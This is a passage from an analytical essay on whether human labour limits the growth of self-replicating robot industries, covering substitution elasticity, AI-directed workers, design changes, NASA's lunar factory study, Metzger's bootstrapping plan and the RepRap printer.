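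| Robots at work | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Added by one more robot | Added by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 10 million | 10 million | 1 | 1 |
| 81 million | 10 million | 50 million | 0.31 | 25 |
| 729 million | 10 million | 90 million | 0.01 | 81 |

At σ = 0, any robots beyond the first nine million stand idle. At σ = 0.5, every robot is useful, but each adds less than the one before. If a tenth of robots wear out each year, then once there are about 200 million, an extra robot no longer adds enough output to replace itself. Building more robots only to make robots would then be pointless. Output at that point is 72 million a year, so the practical limit is about 70 times what people could make alone, not 100.

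The last column shows how valuable human work would become. With 81 million robots in use, one more person would add as much output as 81 more robots, so firms would pay a great deal for any machine that saved human time. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages would eventually make full automation profitable even if the machines stayed expensive, provided someone could build them at some price. A shortage of people would therefore tend to raise λ. The size of the increase would depend on engineering, since high wages don't guarantee that a repair robot will work.

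### When the limit disappears

If σ is above 1, no task is essential, and enough of the automated work can replace the human work entirely. At σ = 2, for example,

output = (√(fM) + √((1 − f)H))² / w.

With no people, output is still fM/w. If f is 0.5, p/w is 1 and a tenth of robots wear out each year, the robot stock eventually grows by 40 per cent a year, even though robots never learn the other half of the tasks.

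Even without a limit, growth isn't certain. At σ = 1.1 and f = 0.5, robots working alone would make only about a thousandth as many robots as they would if they could do every task, so they would wear out faster than they could replace themselves.

It is hard to imagine a physical product with σ above 1. A robot with no wiring would have to work if it had enough gearboxes. But machines as a whole can become good substitutes for labour even if individual tasks can't replace each other, because machines can learn all the tasks. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as

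Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each of them produces. When the output is more machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Their number then grows exponentially even if A never improves, as long as it exceeds the rate of wear and owners reinvest enough.

Trammell and Korinek mention two situations in which machines can have this effect without replacing people everywhere. The first is a shortage of machines. If automation advances faster than firms can build machines, people still do some tasks that machines could do, so each new machine replaces human labour directly. The second is when machines can replace people in making machines but not in making consumer goods. The stock of machines can then grow rapidly on its own, while human labour may hold back the output of other goods. So robot production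 can grow exponentially even if robots are bad at cutting hair or teaching children, but only if they can do everything in their own supply chain.

### What σ is in practice

The studies behind Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 all put it below 1, but their estimates vary. Oberfield and Raval get 0.5 to 0.7, Young gets about 0.4 to 0.5, and Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies supports an average of 0.3.

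The review doesn't settle whether 0.5 or 0.3 is the better value. In January, when Jones and Tonetti still used 0.5, they cited the review as an example of surveys that typically find medians around 0.5. At f = 0.9, changing the value from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the maximum output from 100 times what people could make alone to 27 times.

The estimates are upper limits because they include cases where firms automated new tasks. The formula treats those cases as a rise in f, so counting the full effect in both σ and λ would overstate growth.

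A robot's supply chain may have an even lower σ in the short run. Once a design with 28 actuators is fixed, each robot needs 28 gearboxes, and extra frames can't replace a missing gearbox. Most of the evidence also comes from moderate changes in equipment per worker. The limit at σ = 0.5 applies when robots do hundreds of times as much work as people, and nobody has observed an industry like that.

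Over a longer period, the industry has more ways to substitute for human labour, and some require no new robot skills. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours of work to make, of which people do 5 per cent, or 50 hours. If repairing a broken robot would take a mechanic 60 hours, the industry saves human time by scrapping it and making another. If the human share fell to 1 per cent, any repair that took a mechanic more than ten hours would use more human time than making a new robot. Replacing robots this way would use more steel and far more robot labour, but the industry would have plenty of robot labour by then.

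New technology can also make substitution easier. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the Industrial Revolution, describes how a shortage of land held back growing cities and early industry between 1600 and 1800. Steam power then let people use coal instead of energy grown on farmland, and growth accelerated. If land had stayed as important as before, rents would have soared, but they barely rose. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't justify using a high σ for robot production today, because the bottleneck lasted two centuries before the substitute arrived.

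A value between 0 and 0.3 seems the most sensible assumption for the first years of rapid growth. At f = 0.9, that puts the limit somewhere between 10 and 27 times what people could make alone.

### Moving people into robot production

Hiring more people can raise output even at σ = 0. If the workforce along the whole supply chain grew from one million people to 100 million, maximum output would also rise 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings. At f = 0.9 and half a worker-year per robot, 100 million people could support the production of two billion robots a year. If each robot lasted ten years, the stock would level off at 20 billion, more than twice the number of people on Earth.

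A hundred million people would be more than half of the US labour force, but robot supply chains cross many countries. Some of the workers could come from offices. Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over cognitive work first, leaving physical work as the best option for many people. They guess that this could easily double the number of manual workers. That is plausible for a rich country where half the workforce has desk jobs, but less so for the world as a whole, where most workers already do manual jobs. Some displaced office workers would also rather live on savings or benefits than retrain for manual work.

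New workers would be less skilled at first. If the 99 million newcomers each did half as much as an experienced worker, the workforce would produce about 50 times as much as before instead of 100 times, which is only one doubling fewer. A more serious problem is that some jobs can't use novices at all. For example, a gear grinder has to hold a tolerance of a few micrometres, and the gearbox may not work if a novice misses it.

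Hiring raises the limit only once, since the workforce can't outgrow the population for long.

### People directed by AI

Each person could also get more done. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing phones or other sensors so that an AI system can watch what they do and tell them how to do it better. The system would learn from everyone's work and coordinate large projects as they changed. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots do most of the work, a figure reached by multiplying three factors to get 12 and rounding down.

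| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm do 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Firms well above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 | People leave office jobs that AI has taken over |

The last factor doesn't belong in a calculation that already uses f and H, because including it would wrongly double the answer. If AI takes over the office half of the work, f rises to about 0.5 and the limit of 1/(1 − f) doubles because people move to the other half. If the new manual workers come from outside the robot industry, they are already counted in the increase in H. Without this factor, AI direction raises output sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings.

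The factor for individual workers depends on how much workers differ in output. Davidson and Hadshar use a study of mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above the mean does 1.2 times as much as the average. They assume a normal distribution and place the best workers three standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9.

According to a comment on the Forethought note, David Manheim objects to the assumption that worker productivity is normally distributed. He thinks it more likely that a few workers are many times better than the rest, in which case AI direction could raise output by much more than the estimate. Another study cited in the note's footnotes is consistent with his view, with workers one, two and three standard deviations up being 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median worker.

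Manheim may be right about the distribution, but the conclusion doesn't follow so easily. AI can pass on a good worker's methods, but not strong hands or 20 years of practice at judging a weld. If the very best workers are 25 times as good as the median, their advantage probably includes a lot that instructions can't convey. Machines also set the pace of many factory jobs, so no worker on those lines could do 25 times as much as the others.

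The factor for firms has a similar weakness, because the best firms may have better equipment as well as better management. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by raising firms two standard deviations instead of three. They also consider a sixfold gain too aggressive for their estimate of how quickly automated factories could double.

AI direction might help most with the jobs that are hardest for robots. A mechanic facing an unfamiliar machine spends much of the time working out what is wrong, and an AI system with data on thousands of similar faults could shorten the diagnosis. It could also train newcomers faster, which would make hiring more effective. But laying cables by feel inside a crowded cabinet would probably still take about as long.

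Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work, so this gain also comes only once. There is little historical reason to expect people to keep improving at the same task. Jones and Tonetti suspect that today's college graduates are not much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. In their accounts for US private business, improvement in people's own work and all productivity growth not due to machines add up to at most −0.1 per cent a year. If automation was half as fast as they estimate, that bound rises to 1.1 per cent a year, which is still far too slow to sustain rapid growth in the number of robots.

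### Designing the human work away

Engineers can also change the product or the factory so that neither a person nor a robot has to do a task. Jones and Tonetti treat tilling the soil as a single task that farmers have done by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor. A crop that grew in untilled soil would remove the task. Rigid joints that carried power and signals through built-in contacts would likewise remove much of the work of wiring a robot.

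A design like this can be worth having even if it takes more work in total. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours to make, and people do 100 of them, including 40 hours of wiring. A new design eliminates the hand wiring but adds 200 hours of machining, all done by robots.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hours | 900 | 1,100 |
| Human hours | 100 | 60 |
| Total hours | 1,000 | 1,160 |
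| Output of a fixed human workforce | 1 | 1.67 |

The new design raises the human limit by two-thirds. It also lowers p/w by 14 per cent, so the stock would grow more slowly while robots were scarce. An industry should therefore keep the old design at first and switch to the new one when human labour becomes the limit.

If people still have to do some of the work, one of the recommendations for a fully automated economy is reversed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder recommends that such an economy use old production methods that need more labour and less machinery. He uses US tables going back to 1947, which are good evidence that industries can make the same things with very different mixtures of the two. But when human labour is the limit, an old method that added 20 per cent to the human work per unit of output would lower the maximum output by 17 per cent, however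 much machinery it saved.

A single redesign raises the limit once, as hiring or AI direction does. But engineers can keep redesigning a product, and if they remove a constant fraction of the remaining human work every year, the growth rate rises. Removing 10 per cent a year would let a constant workforce raise output by 11 per cent a year, even if σ = 0 and robots learned nothing new. Rapid growth would help new designs spread, because in an industry that doubled every year, seven-eighths of all factories would be less than three years old.

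The easy changes would probably come first, so this rate could fall over time, as λ could. New designs can also create new work for people. Trammell and Korinek warn that counting how quickly machines take over today's tasks can make full automation look closer than it is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. If removing 40 hours of wiring added 40 hours of fault-finding in the new joints, the human limit would stay the same.

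One-time gains could sustain growth for a long time if the industry combined them. Suppose it hired 99 million newcomers who were half as productive as its first million workers, AI direction made everyone six times as productive, and a single redesign removed 40 per cent of the human work. Maximum output would rise about 500-fold, or nine doublings. At one doubling every 14 months, human labour would not limit growth for another ten and a half years, even if σ = 0 and robots gained no new skills. If AI direction only doubled productivity, the period would be about eight and a half years.

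## What incomplete self-replicating machines have shown

Nobody has yet run a robot industry at f = 0.9 to test whether human work limits its growth as the models predict. The closest evidence comes from machines that can make most of themselves but need some outside input. Engineers have designed several for the Moon, where any part the machines can't make would have to arrive by rocket, and hobbyists on Earth have built thousands of copies of another.

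### Three ways to measure closure

Closure is the share of itself that a system supplies. Engineers can measure it by number of parts, by weight or by hours of work, and the three methods can give very different results. Suppose a machine that prints plastic parts has 100 parts and weighs 10 kilograms. Making another one takes 50 hours of work, including the work that goes into the parts its owner buys.

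| What the new machine needs | Parts | Mass | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic parts, printed by the old machine | 70 | 2 kg | 5 hours |
| Metal frame, bought | 10 | 6 kg | 5 hours |
| Motors and electronics, bought | 20 | 2 kg | 30 hours |
| Assembly by a person | – | – | 10 hours |
| Closure | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Even the part count is somewhat arbitrary. If the owner also counted 100 screws, closure by parts would drop to 35 per cent, although the machine would be the same.

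Von Neumann, who did the first serious work on self-reproducing machines, noticed that a suitable choice of parts could make the problem trivial. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. The first robot makes a working copy of itself, but somebody else has done nearly all the work.

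Closure by work is the most useful measure for a robot industry because it corresponds to the capability share f. On the Moon, closure by mass matters more because sending each kilogram from Earth is expensive.

### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle describe an earlier NASA calculation that illustrates the benefit. A 100-tonne plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells. If it could copy itself, ten doublings would produce just over 1,000 plants, which could then make the same amount in six years.

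Freitas and Gilbreath's report describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig up lunar soil and pave the ground, a chemical plant would extract the elements, and other machines would cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make another 100 tonnes of its own components in a year.

The team chose both main figures as trial values. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. When the team estimated the mass of each subsystem, the total came to between 63 and 146 tonnes. That range is consistent with the assumed hundred tonnes but does little to confirm it.

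After a year of setting up, the number of factories would double every working year, reaching 512 by the end of year ten. Together they would make about 51,000 tonnes a year. Freitas and Merkle show that the number could multiply by up to e (about 2.7) in each cycle, instead of by two, if each section of a new factory started work as soon as it was ready. The team's headline figure of a million tonnes a year within ten years assumes this faster growth. Those are working years, and ten of them correspond to 20 calendar years in the team's table. All this growth is calculated, because nobody has built the factory.

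The basic design was supposed to make everything it needed, including electronics. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed would have about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, so the casting robot would have to shape a mould about every 30 seconds. Proving that the factory could make every part would have taken tens of thousands of hours of analysis. The team instead listed the types of part common in machines on Earth, such as screws, springs and pipes, and argued that the factory could probably make them all.

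The calculation for raw materials is more exact. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of machine is

soil = share of the element in the machine / (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

Suppose a 1-kilogram machine is 50 per cent aluminium, 49 per cent iron and 1 per cent copper. Lunar soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium, and the team assumes that the plant recovers 93 per cent of it, so the aluminium takes about 8 kilograms of soil. Those 8 kilograms also contain more than enough iron. But the soil has only 14 parts per million of copper, so the copper would take about 750 kilograms.

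The team did this calculation for three possible mixtures of elements.

| Mixture | Elements | Soil per kg of machine for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90 per cent closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) conclude in *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory* that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest.

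Engineers sometimes call these imports "vitamin parts", and they might include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Several studies had found that space factories could get 90 to 96 per cent of their materials locally, but those factories made other products, not copies of themselves. One of them, according to the National Space Society, would have made about 100,000 tonnes of products a year and used 7,800 tonnes of material from Earth. Those imports would be expensive, but they wouldn't have to grow, because the number of factories would stay the same.

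If the lunar factory imported 5 to 10 per cent of its mass, the first copy would need 5 to 10 tonnes from Earth. In the tenth working year, 256 new factories would need 1,280 to 2,560 tonnes, or about 50 to 100 Apollo missions' worth. The next year's new factories would need twice as much.

### The import rule

Let K be the total mass of a stock of machines, g its yearly growth rate and δ the fraction that wears out each year. If a fraction v of each new machine has to come from outside, then

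imports per year = v(g + δ)K.

When v is constant, imports must grow exponentially at the same rate as the stock. If suppliers can send only X tonnes a year, production can't exceed X/v, and the stock levels off at X/(vδ). With a constant supply, exponential growth continues only if v shrinks as fast as the stock grows. More generally,

growth of import-limited production = growth of X + rate at which v shrinks.

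Human labour limits robot production in the same way, with H in place of X and (1 − f)w in place of v.

The table shows the imports for 1,000 tonnes of machines that double in mass every year, ignoring wear.

| Year | New machines | Imports if v = 10% | Imports if v = 1% | Imports if v starts at 10% and halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 t | 100 t | 10 t | 100 t |
| 5 | 16,000 t | 1,600 t | 160 t | 100 t |
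| 10 | 512,000 t | 51,200 t | 5,120 t | 100 t |

Raising closure from 90 to 99 per cent only postpones the same import bill by a little over three years.

Reducing v can also make the system bigger. A factory that needs ball bearings can add a machine to make them, but that machine has its own parts, some of which may need further machines. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that if making each part requires one or more new parts on average, the list of parts never ends. If the average stays at a number a below 1, the full list is 1/(1 − a) times as long as the original. It is twice as long at a = 0.5 and ten times as long at a = 0.9.

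### Closing the gap one generation at a time

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes sending the Moon 7.7 tonnes of equipment that can't copy itself, rather than a complete self-replicating factory. This equipment would make cruder machines, two and a half times as heavy because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Those machines would then make better ones, and closure would increase with each generation.

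| Generation | Who runs the robots | Main electronics supply | Target for electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, mostly from Earth | Complete machines from Earth | – |
| 2 | People on Earth | Electronics boxes from Earth | – |
| 2.5 | People on Earth | Boxes from Earth, crude components from the Moon | – |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | Circuit boards from the Moon, chips from Earth | 90% |
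| 4 | Robots, closely supervised | The Moon, which also starts building chip-making machines | 95% |
| 5 | Robots, loosely supervised | The Moon, including chips | 99% |
| 6 | Robots, almost alone | The Moon | 100% |

Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7 tonnes, so a lunar industry that made everything else would have 95 per cent closure by mass. Its closure by work would probably be much lower, since making chips takes heavy and complex equipment.

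Metzger and colleagues modelled the plan in a spreadsheet, usually with two years per generation. If the machines work at full speed, rockets deliver a total of 41 tonnes, and the last generation has a mass of up to 40,000 tonnes, including up to 100,000 humanoid robots. If electronics still made up 5 per cent of the mass and all came from Earth, that generation alone would need 2,000 tonnes of imports. At the paper's launch prices, sending those imports to Earth orbit with the fuel to reach the Moon would cost about $80 billion, compared with $1.6 billion for the 41 tonnes.

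The import rule explains the difference. In the full-speed case, the mass of machines grows about fourfold per generation on average. Between generations 3 and 4, the imported share of electronics halves, so electronics imports would roughly double. The share then falls to a fifth of its previous level, slightly faster than the industry grows, and finally drops to zero.

A slower version of the plan makes even better use of the rule, needing 12 tonnes of deliveries instead of 41, but the industry reaches any given size about eight years later. The machines run at half speed, and their total mass stays near 100 tonnes until the industry can make everything itself and starts to grow rapidly.

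This growth is also only calculated, and it relies on optimistic assumptions. Each printer in the model makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, whereas commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take as long as ten years. Metzger and colleagues expect casting to solve this problem. Growth also depends on sunlight, and the industry ends up less than a tenth as large if the machines have power for 40 per cent of the time instead of 70. Most importantly, the closure percentages are targets entered into the model, so the spreadsheet calculates what happens if v falls on schedule but doesn't test whether engineers could make it fall.

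The launch figures also leave out the people who operate the robots from Earth. A robot working 70 per cent of the time would run for about 6,100 hours a year, the equivalent of three full-time jobs. If 100,000 robots still needed constant operators, the industry would employ 300,000 operators, even if its machines were made entirely from lunar materials. Metzger and colleagues recognise that this growing workforce would be expensive, so they plan to make each generation of robots more autonomous. Their plan therefore needs the human share to fall as well as v.

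### The printer that people put together

RepRap is a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. Unlike the lunar factories, it has been built, and thousands have been made. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath, never intended it to reproduce alone. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, compare its owners to the bees that pollinate clover. People are good at fitting parts together and machines are good at making them accurately, so the printer makes a kit and a person assembles it. In return, the owner gets a machine that can also print useful things, such as the sandals, door handles and coat hooks that were among the early examples.

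The designers chose a manufacturing method that would leave as few difficult parts as possible. They rejected milling because it needed a heavy base to withstand the cutting forces, and methods that used lasers or inkjet heads because a printer probably couldn't make those parts. Anything the printer couldn't make had to be cheap and available worldwide.

By June 2008, team member Vik Olliver had assembled a second RepRap in Auckland using parts printed by the first. Engineer Live's *Machine replicates its own components* says the machine had copied all of its printed parts, while The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* says it had copied most of them. Either way, the plastic parts were only some of the components, and a person assembled the machine.

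According to the RepRap project's website, the printer makes 70 per cent of its own parts. Sells's 2009 thesis, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, discusses a future ratio of 94 per cent. Sells thought the printer was unlikely to make its motors, cables, heating element and some of its electronics until the far future. Even a machine that printed 94 per cent of its parts would have low closure by work if a person still had to assemble it and factories still had to make the motors.

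Jones and colleagues estimate that people had made about 4,500 RepRaps within two and a half years. They had earlier estimated about 2,500 after a year and a half. That is an average of nearly 1,700 a year for the first year and a half, then 2,000 in the following year. If the number had grown exponentially from one machine to 4,500 at a constant rate, there would have been only about 160 after a year and a half. Two rough estimates can't establish how the number grew, but these look more like linear growth than exponential growth.

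The number of printers did grow, but the counts don't show how many came from other RepRaps. According to Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, only a tiny percentage of owners were printing other printers by 2016, because a mass-produced one cost much less than printing the parts and buying the rest. The article is an opinion piece with no survey data, but its reasoning is sound. A machine that can make most of itself won't multiply by copying itself if a specialised factory can make it more cheaply.

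RepRap was supposed to copy itself in people's homes, one machine at a time, but home-printed printers could not compete with printers manufactured at scale. This is weaker evidence against self-replicating industries than it may seem, because a robot industry would use specialised factories and could benefit from the same economies of scale.

Other machines can assemble copies of themselves but cannot make the parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a design by the US company Zyvex in which a microscopic robot arm assembles a second arm, the two assemble two more, and so on until there is no room left. The arms do all of the assembly, but their parts, power and instructions come from outside. Jones and colleagues mention a real robot from 2003 that assembled copies of itself from ready-made modules in 135 seconds. A machine that combined assembly with making parts would still depend on outside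 mines, smelters and chip factories.

### How far the parallel with human work goes

RepRap's spread owed much to its users' labour. If assembling a printer takes 20 hours, a fixed team of ten people each working 2,000 hours a year could assemble at most 1,000 a year. But nearly every new RepRap brought a new owner who was willing to assemble it, so the supply of human work could grow with the number of printers. In the simple model's notation, n could be as high as the growth rate of the stock, and f didn't need to rise.

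A robot industry could also multiply with human help, but only while it was small enough to keep hiring the workers it needed. It would have to pay them, whereas many RepRap owners assembled their printers because they enjoyed it or wanted to own one. If people had stopped assembling RepRaps, production of new ones would have stopped, however many printers were already running. Replication is self-sustaining only if it would continue without human labour.

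RepRap's reliance on bought parts is a second reason to be cautious about generalising from its success. The world's factories already made far more motors and circuit boards than a few thousand printers required, so the supply of imported parts never limited RepRap's growth. A robot industry would have the same advantage only while it was small compared with its suppliers.

Parts can also require far more human work than their mass suggests. In the example at the start of this section, the motors and electronics are a fifth of the machine's mass but account for three-fifths of the work. A robot factory could reach 95 per cent closure by mass and still depend on people for most of the work if the missing 5 per cent consisted of hand-calibrated sensors. Missing parts are easier to deal with than missing labour in one respect, because an industry can stockpile chips before it expands but can't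 store an electrician's spare hours unless the electrician uses them to make something in advance.

Freitas and Zachary describe an early plan that gives a more direct measure of human work. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots. It expected 100 supervisors to produce goods worth about $70 million in the first year, and hoped that 200 people would produce $300 million a year five years later. Output would have grown by 29 per cent a year, continuously compounded. About 14 points of that growth would have come from hiring and 15 from a fall in human work per dollar of output.

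These were a company's plans for one plant, and they left out the people who worked for its suppliers. If the plant opened on schedule, robots have been making robots for almost 46 years. World output of robot arms now takes about eight years to double. Limited demand is probably a large part of why it doesn't grow faster, because most of these arms can do only a narrow range of jobs and each factory needs a limited number of them.
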